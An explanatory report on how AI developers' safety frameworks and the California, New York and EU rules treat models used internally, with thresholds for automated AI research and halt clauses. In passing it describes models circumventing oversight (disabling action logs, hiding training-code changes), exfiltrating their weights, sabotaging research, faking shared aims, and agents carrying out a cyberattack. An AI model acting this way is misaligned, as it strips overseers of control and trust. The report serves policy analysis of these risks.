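# How the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Meta, xAI and other AI developers treat internal use

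## Frontier safety frameworks, and the difference between development, internal use and release

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if a model has one. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, Meta the Frontier AI Framework, and xAI the Risk Management Framework. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a primer on the idea in the same period. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

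Most of these documents deal with a short list of extreme dangers that could harm very many people or cost tens of billions of dollars. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons come up most often, along with large cyberattacks. Another danger is that a model could speed up or carry out the research that produces better AI models. OpenAI calls this AI self-improvement, and other developers call it automated AI R&D (research and development). Developers agree much less about whether to cover this danger. In METR's December 2025 tabulation, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Magic, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered it, and the other six developers, including Meta and xAI, did not.

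### If this capability, then that response

A developer sets a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, and specifies how it will respond if testing shows that a model has reached it. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, developers typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first concerns what the model could do without extra protection. The second concerns residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place, and determines whether the developer may release the model or train it further.

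Under one of OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches the level the company calls High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then add safeguards before releasing the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Finally, the company judges whether those safeguards have made the risk small enough.

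The scheme's advantage is that a developer can commit to safeguards before a dangerous capability exists, without having to put them in place until they are needed. Its weakness is the last step, in which the developer itself judges the residual risk and chooses what to measure it against. The developer can use the risk at a fixed date, such as 2023, which gives a stable baseline but could hold a careful company back while less careful ones go ahead. Or it can count only the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this second approach allows "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk, no single addition crosses the threshold, and the total keeps rising.

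### The Seoul commitments

Publishing a safety framework became a shared commitment on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish its framework by the next AI summit, in France. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later.

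The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

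On its face this is a strong promise, and it plainly covers development as well as release. But it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate". The signatories also allowed for their approaches to change, provided they explained the changes publicly. They defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", which a company could take to mean either giving customers access or using a model anywhere, including internally. Under the first reading, a model used only inside the company would not count as deployed.

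### Three things a developer can do with a model

| Activity | What the developer does | Who works with the model | What remains if the developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Trains, fine-tunes and tests the model | The people building and testing it | The weights, which someone could still steal |
| Internal use (internal deployment) | Runs the model for its own work, including AI research | Its own staff, and other AI systems inside the company | The weights, plus the code and research the model has already produced |
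| Release (external deployment) | Gives customers, partners or the public access to the model or its weights | Outsiders | With online access, only the developer's own copy; with downloadable weights, copies that nobody can recall |

Internal use has drawn the least attention of the three. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They point out that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get, and that the company can use it for unusually valuable work, above all AI research.

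The line between development and internal use is blurred in practice. An engineer who checks whether a model can fix a bug in the training software is testing the model. If the engineer then keeps the fix and moves on to the next bug, that is internal use, though the activity looks much the same.

The distinction matters a lot, though, for the wording of a framework. Suppose tests show that a fully trained model has reached its developer's highest threshold. A release condition forbids the developer to give outsiders access, which it may not have planned to do. A halt clause, which stops further development, forbids more training. Read literally, neither prevents several hundred of the developer's engineers from using the model to help design its successor.

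The frameworks that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* differ on whether to halt development, deployment or both. At its Critical level, the higher of two, OpenAI's response is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Amazon promises only not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot appropriately mitigate. Microsoft commits to pausing both development and deployment. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, restricts deployment if it cannot protect the model against misuse, and pauses further work on the model's capabilities if it cannot secure the weights. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Its list of common elements has no separate entry for halting internal use.

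Some frameworks do address internal use. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal review before "large scale internal deployments" of a model that has reached its threshold for machine-learning research. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents "deployed only internally". (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a code editor, instead of only answering questions.) To see how a company treats internal use, a reader therefore has to consider its rules on scope and safeguards as well as its halt clause.

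### Why internal use matters for AI research

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explained why testing powerful AI models only before release is not enough. Pre-sale testing makes sense when the main danger is to the buyer, as with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, but a powerful AI model can do harm during internal use, before such a test takes place. Thieves can steal the weights of a model that no customer has ever used, and employees can misuse it. An agent with goals its developer did not intend could also sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while no one outside knows it exists.

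Another reason is that developers gain from using a model for AI research before they release it. Once a model can write training code, run experiments and interpret the results, it helps its developer build the next model sooner. That model is better at the same work, so it shortens the wait for the one after. Stix and colleagues expected this to favour whichever company was already ahead, and thought that developers might come to use some of their best systems only internally, without ever releasing them.

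METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured this effect at one company. Over eleven weeks, a small team studied internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

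A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it through in steps:

- A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. So the methods must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
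- Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discovery two to three times faster then takes four to nine times the labour.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra puts the current figure at around ten.

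Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own productivity gain from internal models at about twelvefold. The two numbers are close, but one comes from a very simple model and the other from people's impressions of their own productivity. If labour matters more than experiments, the square in the second step becomes a smaller power and the result is lower. The direction of the argument is more reliable than the exact number. Because the need for computing power and experiments slows progress, a modest change in the pace of progress can hide a very large change in who or what is doing the research.

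The gap between the models developers have and the models they sell appears to be growing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that did this would satisfy any release condition, but its most capable models would all be in internal use, which many release conditions do not cover.

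### A test case and four questions

A hypothetical case shows what each framework covers and what it doesn't. A developer has finished training a model but hasn't released it. The model can do most of a research engineer's work, and the developer runs thousands of copies on its own computers to help build the next model.

Each detail of this scenario rules out an easy answer. Training is over, so a promise to stop training comes too late. The model has no outside users, so conditions on release don't apply. The capability is skill at research, which a company that tests only for weapons and cyberattacks might never measure. Human reviewers would struggle to read everything that thousands of copies produced. This is also an ordinary commercial situation, in which nobody has stolen anything or set out to do harm.

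Four questions then apply to each framework.

1. **Does a threshold name this capability?** If none does, the model can pass every test its developer has promised to run, and the remaining questions hardly arise. Where a threshold does exist, its height matters. A developer might set it at a model that helps engineers noticeably, or at one that replaces a whole research team, and the model in the test case would pass the first and perhaps fall short of the second.

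2. **Does crossing it stop further training?** Here it matters whether the developer has promised to stop work on this particular model or on its successors too. Under the narrower promise, the thousands of copies could go on preparing a new training run, and the developer could start it. Under the wider one they could still do the research, but the company could not yet turn the results into a better model.

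3. **Does it stop or condition internal use of the finished model?** A developer could forbid such use outright. It could also allow it on terms: closer monitoring, limits on which systems the copies may touch, or written approval from a named person. Or it could have promised nothing on the point, in which case the copies keep running.

4. **What lets the developer carry on anyway?** In OpenAI's second framework, for example, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept residual risk. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards when a competitor has released a comparable system without similar protection, though only if it publicly acknowledges the change and confirms that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. And since these are the companies' own documents, a developer that finds a clause inconvenient can publish a new version without it,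 unless a law or a contract prevents that.

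## What California, New York and the European Union require on internal use

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have since given safety frameworks some legal force. All three address a developer's own use of its models, though none names a capability at which a developer must stop using a model internally. The two American laws require a written process and regular confidential reports. The EU's Code of Practice goes further, because a company that signs it agrees not to go on developing, selling or using a model whose risks the company itself has judged unacceptable.

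Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Commission released its Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models.

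All three texts pick out those models by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Companies that signed, for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
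| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, for the AI Act duties behind it |
| Who receives reports on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

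### California: a duty to describe, and a confidential summary

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, two of which concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". An agent would circumvent oversight if, for example, it switched off the program logging its actions or hid a change to the training code from the engineer reviewing it.

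SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment under the California law. The Seoul signatories left open whether it does. Because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new model, the developer need not publish one for a model it keeps internal, however heavily its own staff rely on it.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning too. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

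- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include speeding up AI research. Under this wording, a developer could comply without setting a threshold for that capability, as long as its framework addressed the risk of a research model escaping control.

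The company must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a secure portal for submitting the summaries. These are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them. An earlier draft would have required companies to make their internal-use assessments public, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

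Developers must report serious incidents faster, normally within 15 days. Most of the incidents the statute lists involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The one exception is a model using deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which the developer must report if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This could happen entirely inside a company, without outsiders knowing.

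Employees might then be the only people able to report a problem. SB 53 gives special protection to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. That protection doesn't cover an engineer who only works with the model, though California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation.

### How a published framework becomes enforceable

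SB 53 holds each company to what it has published but sets no minimum level of safety. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

If a company's framework commits it to stop training a model at a certain threshold and it continues anyway, the Attorney General can now sue it for breaking that promise. If the framework only sets conditions for releasing the model, the same conduct breaks no promise that the Attorney General could enforce.

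This gives companies a reason to promise less, because precise commitments expose them to penalties far more than vague ones do. They can also change a commitment without anyone's approval, though they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

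The penalties are small: $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test, and negligible for the largest developers. A public lawsuit might worry them more. California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's agents carried out in July 2026, but the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and nuisance law rather than SB 53.

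### New York: nearly the same text, with a closer regulator

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not bind developers until 1 January 2027. Its clauses on internal use match California's almost word for word, including the one about models circumventing oversight, but the Act requires slightly more. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the regulator's agreement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred or having good reason to believe so. The regulator may also pass summaries of internal-use risk to other government bodies.

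No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. "Operate" is broad enough to include internal use. The statement only has to identify the company, its main owners, its addresses and its contacts, so even a developer with an extremely dangerous model could file one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of costs.

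### The EU Code: deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The AI Act is the binding law in Europe, and the Code sets out one way to comply with it. The Act's duties on general-purpose models came into force on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the current threshold for such models at 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American figure, and the Code has no revenue test to exempt smaller companies.

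The AI Act itself is unclear about internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act requires providers to address risks from the development and use of these models but doesn't specify whether internal use counts. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter described the duties as falling on providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. This leaves doubt about whether the duties cover a model that its developer never sells.

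The Code is more explicit about internal use, and its glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, as Delaney and colleagues set out. It lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk, while SB 53 leaves them out. Signatories must guard against models that copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. They must also tell the AI Office how they have used a model, and how they expect to use it, to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

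Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is the part closest to a halt clause. A signatory specifies its criteria for acceptable risk, assesses whether the model's risks meet them, and then decides whether to go on developing the model, put it on the market or use it. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the model's release, and then assess them again.

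This is a conditional halt that, unlike most, covers the use of a finished model. How often it would stop a company depends on criteria that the company writes itself. But the company must give the AI Office a detailed justification. According to an independent wiki's article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or cannot find a qualified evaluator.

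There is no separate fine for breaking the Code, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave the Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue would be $600 million. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but those remedies are for models on the market, so its power to ask for measures that reduce risk matters more for models in internal use.

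The European Commission's public list of signatories (2025) shows that by August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, along with some smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha of Germany. xAI, whose framework borrows some of the Code's wording, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance some other way.

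### What happens to the unreleased research model

In California, the developer in the test case would have to publish how it reviews risks before extensive internal use, and follow what it published. If it had assessed the catastrophic risk, it would have to send Cal OES a summary on the next reporting date. SB 53 would require it to switch off its thousands of research copies only if its own framework did. New York will also require the disclosure statement, and its regulator will have somewhat more say over timing.

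A company that had signed the EU chapter would have to judge the risk of automated research acceptable before continuing, and defend that judgement to the AI Office. If it couldn't, it would have to reduce the risk first. A developer with lenient criteria might meet this requirement easily. A company that had not signed, and kept the model off the European market, could argue that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

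### A proposed standard for internal-use reports

Much therefore depends on what companies put in their reports, which the American laws leave almost entirely to them. Delaney and colleagues drafted a standard that a company could use in all three jurisdictions. It centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The developer would make one argument about the model acting on its own and another about employees or contractors misusing, stealing or tampering with it. Each argument would cover means, motive and opportunity.

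| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on its own | Skill at AI research and software engineering; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored; cheating on tasks; past misbehaviour | Its permissions; how much of its code enters production without human review; how much bad behaviour the monitors catch |
| An insider misuses the model | Help it gives with weapons or cyberattacks, beyond what public models give | Background checks; past security violations | Number of people with access, especially to versions without safety filters; logging; approval rules |

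The standard would also fill the gap that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves around AI research. A company would report, for example, what share of engineering tasks in its own code the model can complete. It would also report how much computing power it spends on experiments designed by AI models and by people, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions, such as approving a new training run. A regulator could use these figures to notice early that research was speeding up, and a common format would let it compare companies.

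The time between a model's first internal use and its announcement could also fall entirely between two quarterly reports. Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues propose tying reporting to the model instead. A new internal system would be covered if it posed more risk than anything the developer had released, because it was more capable, had weaker safeguards, or had been through a new kind of training that made its goals harder to check. If the system undermined the existing safety case, the company would have 14 days to send a new or amended one. Quarterly reports would remain as a backstop, since many small changes can add up to a much riskier system.

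Material about insiders would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because describing the defences could help someone get round them. The rest could appear in a redacted public summary. Companies would have to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. This would help regulators, who otherwise couldn't tell from a short, confident summary whether a company had looked for a problem and found none or hadn't looked at all.

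Delaney and colleagues would ask a developer to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. The main weakness of this test is that it permits more dangerous internal models as public ones grow more dangerous, a problem the Frontier Model Forum warned about as "risk creep." Quarterly reports would reveal this but wouldn't stop it. The evidence may also get weaker as models improve, because a company can't keep arguing that its model lacks the skill to do harm. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about a model's motives to matter most in the long run, but these are hard to support because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

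No company has to adopt the standard, and it would be of little use to a regulator that lacks the staff to examine submissions. New York is better placed than California to make parts of it compulsory, because its new office has the power to write rules implementing the RAISE Act and to consider additional reporting requirements. SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar general power.

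## OpenAI's framework documents, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Between the beta and version 2, OpenAI raised the level of research skill that counts as Critical and made it easier to continue past that level. It also wrote its first explicit rules for agents that only its own staff use. OpenAI was still using version 2 in September 2026, when it first placed a model at a Critical threshold.

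### The 2023 beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set up a scorecard that rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff would score each model without safeguards, using versions fine-tuned to bring out the danger, and again with safeguards added. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

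Skill at AI research came under model autonomy.

| Level | What the model can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone tells it to | Each step is clear and its result easy to understand |
| Medium | Carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as a rented server; or do well-specified coding tasks in a small practice codebase | The model understands programming well and copes with some real errors |
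| High | Do new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a working codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement | AI research speeds up at once, but the model may not be able to keep the improvements coming |
| Critical | Survive and copy itself in the outside world at a profit, with minimal instructions; or get its own weights out past current security; or do AI research fully autonomously | People might be unable to control it, or it could set off an "intelligence explosion" |

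OpenAI used "intelligence explosion" to mean a cycle in which a system improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements. Its example of fully autonomous research was less demanding. A model would only have to find and confirm, without help, one way to make computing power go twice as far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the beta in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but thought that its Critical thresholds and its High threshold for autonomy were too high.

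OpenAI promised that if a model was approaching the critical risk level, it would have "sufficient mitigations in place for that model" by the time the model reached it. In the company's hypothetical example, staff discover a better way of prompting and now expect a model in training to become critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards that would keep the risk score at high. If OpenAI can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor checks this before the training that would take the model to critical goes ahead. Work that makes the model safer can continue throughout.

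The beta had very little on internal use. In a footnote, OpenAI defined deployment as ways of releasing a technology "for external impact" and development as "activities to enhance the technology". Using a finished model internally to write code isn't deployment under this definition, and it is development only if "the technology" means AI in general. The closest thing to a restriction on internal use was a security rule meant to prevent theft. For a model that scored high before safeguards, OpenAI said it might limit access to named people and run the model only in restricted environments. Such limits could also hinder a team that wanted to run thousands of copies.

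### Version 2 and its thresholds for AI research

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels, dropped persuasion and split up the model autonomy category. AI self-improvement became a "tracked category", alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, which means that OpenAI tests for it and sets thresholds. OpenAI thought self-improvement could bring a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, because it considered their threat models too immature.

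A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this:

- **Leading indicator:** the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- **Lagging indicator:** the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this continues for several months.

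Version 2 raised the threshold for the Critical level. In 2023 a model qualified if it could do research on its own. Under version 2 it has to be superhuman at research or make progress five times faster. Being able to survive and copy itself in the outside world no longer qualifies a model. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz considered all three of the old conditions to be emergencies that fall well short of a superhuman researcher. He noted that breaking out past OpenAI's security could still count under cybersecurity. He also pointed out that if the baseline were 2021 instead of 2024, OpenAI would already have been very close to High when it published version 2.

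Each category has its own list of safeguards for models at High.

| Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for release | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

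Misalignment, meaning goals the developer did not intend, is especially dangerous in a model that does AI research. Yet the self-improvement row lists only security controls, which protect against theft and unauthorised access. AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, was pleased that OpenAI had started addressing misalignment during internal use. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the project judged the High threshold for self-improvement to be low enough, but wanted internal deployments at that level to trigger misalignment safeguards too. Mowshowitz found the omission of these safeguards strange.

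OpenAI's stated reason for asking so little at High is that it treats the level as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. Version 2 also has a general rule that any High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders who review these cases, could use that rule to ask for more than the list contains.

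As Mowshowitz reads the list, OpenAI could sell access to a High research model once its security controls were in place. But a company with something close to a superhuman researcher would have business reasons to keep it from competitors. So in this category, the conditions for internal use may matter far more than the conditions on release.

### How much progress fits inside the speed test

OpenAI's example of the lagging indicator is a generation "sped up to just 4 weeks", which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would complete 6.5 generations in 26 weeks before the test was met. At the 2024 pace, that progress would have taken 130 weeks, or about two and a half years.

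| Pace compared with 2024 | Weeks per generation | How long it lasts | Generations completed | Equivalent time at the 2024 pace | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 6 months | 2.6 | 1 year | No |
| 5 times | 4 | 3 months | 3.25 | 1.25 years | Yes, if three months is "several" |
| 5 times | 4 | 6 months | 6.5 | 2.5 years | Yes |
| 5 times, then 10 times | 4, then 2 | 3 months each | 9.75 | 3.75 years | Yes |

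The last row is arguably more realistic than a steady fivefold pace, because each new model would speed up work on the next. Mowshowitz counted three generations on simple arithmetic, and probably at least four with this effect included, and called the lagging indicator "way too late". OpenAI would be deciding how to handle a model that it had already replaced several times. At the other end of the table, a doubling of the 2024 pace would not meet the test however long it lasted. METR measured an acceleration of similar size at Anthropic in October 2026.

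The test is also hard to run. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to tell whether two are equivalent. Progress is hard to measure even in pre-training, the first, largest and best-studied stage of training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. OpenAI's test compares two rates of progress, one from 2024 and one from the present. If each is uncertain by a factor of three, even a fivefold difference between them is hard to establish. Much recent progress has come from later stages of training, where measurement is worse.

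The lagging indicator is only a backstop, as Mowshowitz learned after first criticising it. The leading indicator should come first, and OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold. This reasonably answers the complaint about timing, but it makes the approach depend almost entirely on recognising a superhuman research scientist, and OpenAI names no benchmark or method for doing that.

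OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the beta, it promised that qualified third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations. In version 2, it promises to work with outside testers if it decides that a deployment warrants outside testing, and if such testing is available and feasible. AI Lab Watch called the new wording weaker but more honest, because in its view OpenAI had ignored the old promise. Self-improvement has had the least outside scrutiny. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

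A proposal from May 2026 would replace both indicators with METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. OpenAI would halt when an independent body, rather than OpenAI itself, found that a model's horizon had passed two months. A good researcher working without AI needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, so models were then perhaps two years from the threshold.

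Two months is an arbitrary figure, but it improves on "several months" because a company would find it hard to reinterpret afterwards. However, to measure a two-month horizon, evaluators need many tasks that take skilled people two months each and have answers that can be checked. The figure also describes only what one copy of a model can do on one task. Thousands of copies with a one-week horizon might greatly speed up research without reaching the threshold, while OpenAI's speed test, despite its faults, would eventually detect the speedup.

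### Specifying safeguards and having them in place

The halt clause in version 2 is almost identical in wording for all three tracked categories. At the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". In the beta, OpenAI had promised to have the safeguards "in place".

Specifying a safeguard only means describing it. Suppose OpenAI decided that a Critical research model needed a second model to check every action it took, and that the checker must miss no more than one act of sabotage in ten thousand. OpenAI would have specified the safeguard as soon as it approved this description. To have it in place, the company would have to build the checker, run it on every action and show that it was that reliable, which might take a year or prove impossible.

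Under this wording, development also never has to stop if OpenAI writes its Critical standard before any model reaches the threshold, because the condition would already be met.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise elsewhere in version 2, where it says that systems that reach Critical "require safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks during development", whether or not it plans to release them. Together, the two passages seem to require OpenAI to stop until it has written the standard, and then to meet the standard as it continues. On a strict reading, this comes close to the beta. But version 2 doesn't expressly require OpenAI to stay stopped while it builds the safeguards. A company in a hurry could write the standard, resume training, and argue that its partly built safeguards were sufficient for now.

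That argument would be hard to refute, because OpenAI has not said what "sufficient" means at the Critical level. Its appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level. AI Lab Watch observed that the requirement to minimise risk "sufficiently" would suit any dangerous capability, and so is almost uninformative. Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical models and wanted OpenAI to say so if it agreed.

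Mowshowitz also argued that a pause has to come before a model becomes Critical. In the beta's hypothetical case, a forecast alone was enough to stop training. Under version 2, OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models it expects to reach Critical, but the halt clause doesn't mention forecasts.

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one, which left time to add the missing standard. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at Critical in cybersecurity.

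### Which internal systems version 2 covers

Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system, including "significant agents deployed only internally", that is "a substantial increase in the capability frontier".

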